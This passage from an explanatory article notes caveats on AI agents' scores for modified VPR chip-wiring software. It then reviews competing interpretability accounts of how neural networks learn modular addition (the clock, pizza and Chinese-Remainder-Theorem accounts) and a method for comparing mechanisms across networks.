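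The scores for mcml need some caution. Ordinary VPR usually failed to wire this design and stopped at the 3,000-second limit, so almost any version that finished would get a large reward for speed. Running time accounts for about 24 of the 27 points that mcml's own version gained. The main result survives without the transfers to mcml, since 14 of the remaining 16 still beat ordinary VPR. Wu and colleagues showed that the changes carry over to other designs, but every experiment used the same release of VPR, the same chip architecture and the same server, so they did not show that the changes carry over to another substrate.

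These agents started from a working program that people had written, and each had to propose a specific mechanism to change. This probably helped keep the results readable. Thompson's search and the search for cellular automata started from random bits instead.

### One addition task and several algorithms

Researchers can also disagree about a system they have analysed thoroughly, such as the small network that learned modular addition. Neel Nanda and colleagues concluded in 2023 that it places numbers around circles and adds their angles, a method later named the clock. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues then found networks that instead average the two numbers' points on the circle, a method they called the pizza, and some networks that contain both mechanisms.

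In a related dispute, researchers disagreed about how networks had learned to combine permutations, or rearrangements of a list. One group thought the networks multiplied matrices, while another found that the networks sorted the inputs into cosets. In modular arithmetic, a coset is a set of numbers that leave the same remainder, such as 1, 4, 7 and 10 when divided by 3.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed that the addition networks all follow one scheme, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem allows someone to identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10 itself. On their account, each group of neurons narrows down the answer in a similar way, but with a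 smooth wave instead of an exact remainder. They model the score for a candidate answer k to a + b on a clock with n hours as

score(k) = Σ cos(2πf(k − a − b)/n)

where the sum runs over the network's frequencies f. For 9 + 5 on a 12-hour clock, frequencies of 1 and 5 give:

| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
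| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With frequency 1 alone, 3 scores almost as high as the correct answer, 2. Adding frequency 5 rules out 3 and leaves 2 well ahead. McCracken and colleagues proved that, with randomly chosen frequencies, the number needed for a clear winner grows only with the logarithm of n. The number of frequencies in their trained networks followed this pattern closely.

The main test replaced the input to each neuron with a fitted wave, and plain networks with one to four layers kept perfect accuracy across a wide range of training conditions. With n = 66, the networks tended to learn frequencies that produce exact cosets, as the remainder account would suggest.

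This is strong evidence that the neurons compute waves, but the clock and pizza accounts also predict waves, so the replacement test supports what the accounts share more than it supports the remainder theorem in particular. Deeper transformers also needed extra waves that depend on a and b together. A network with one hidden layer and no trainable table for encoding its inputs learns about n/2 frequencies, far more than the logarithm of n. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a layer or such a table lowers the number, but they do not know why. They acknowledge that the network might be learning something that everyone has missed. They also extend their proposal to all tasks of this mathematical type, called groups, but they tested only modular addition and relied on earlier work for permutations.

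Whether the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm depends partly on how much detail "algorithm" includes. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, argue that two explanations can be compared only at a chosen level of abstraction. To compare two networks, their method makes many variants of each that should preserve its algorithm, then checks whether the two sets of variants can be told apart by their internal states. They tested it on networks built to detect whether a list contains each of ten numbers exactly once. Four sorting methods had an average similarity of 0.43 with one another, but 0.01 with methods based on counting. Their experiments did not include modular addition, but applying the method to clock and pizza networks would show whether they resemble each other more than either resembles a network with a truly different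 method. Fitting waves to their neurons cannot show this.
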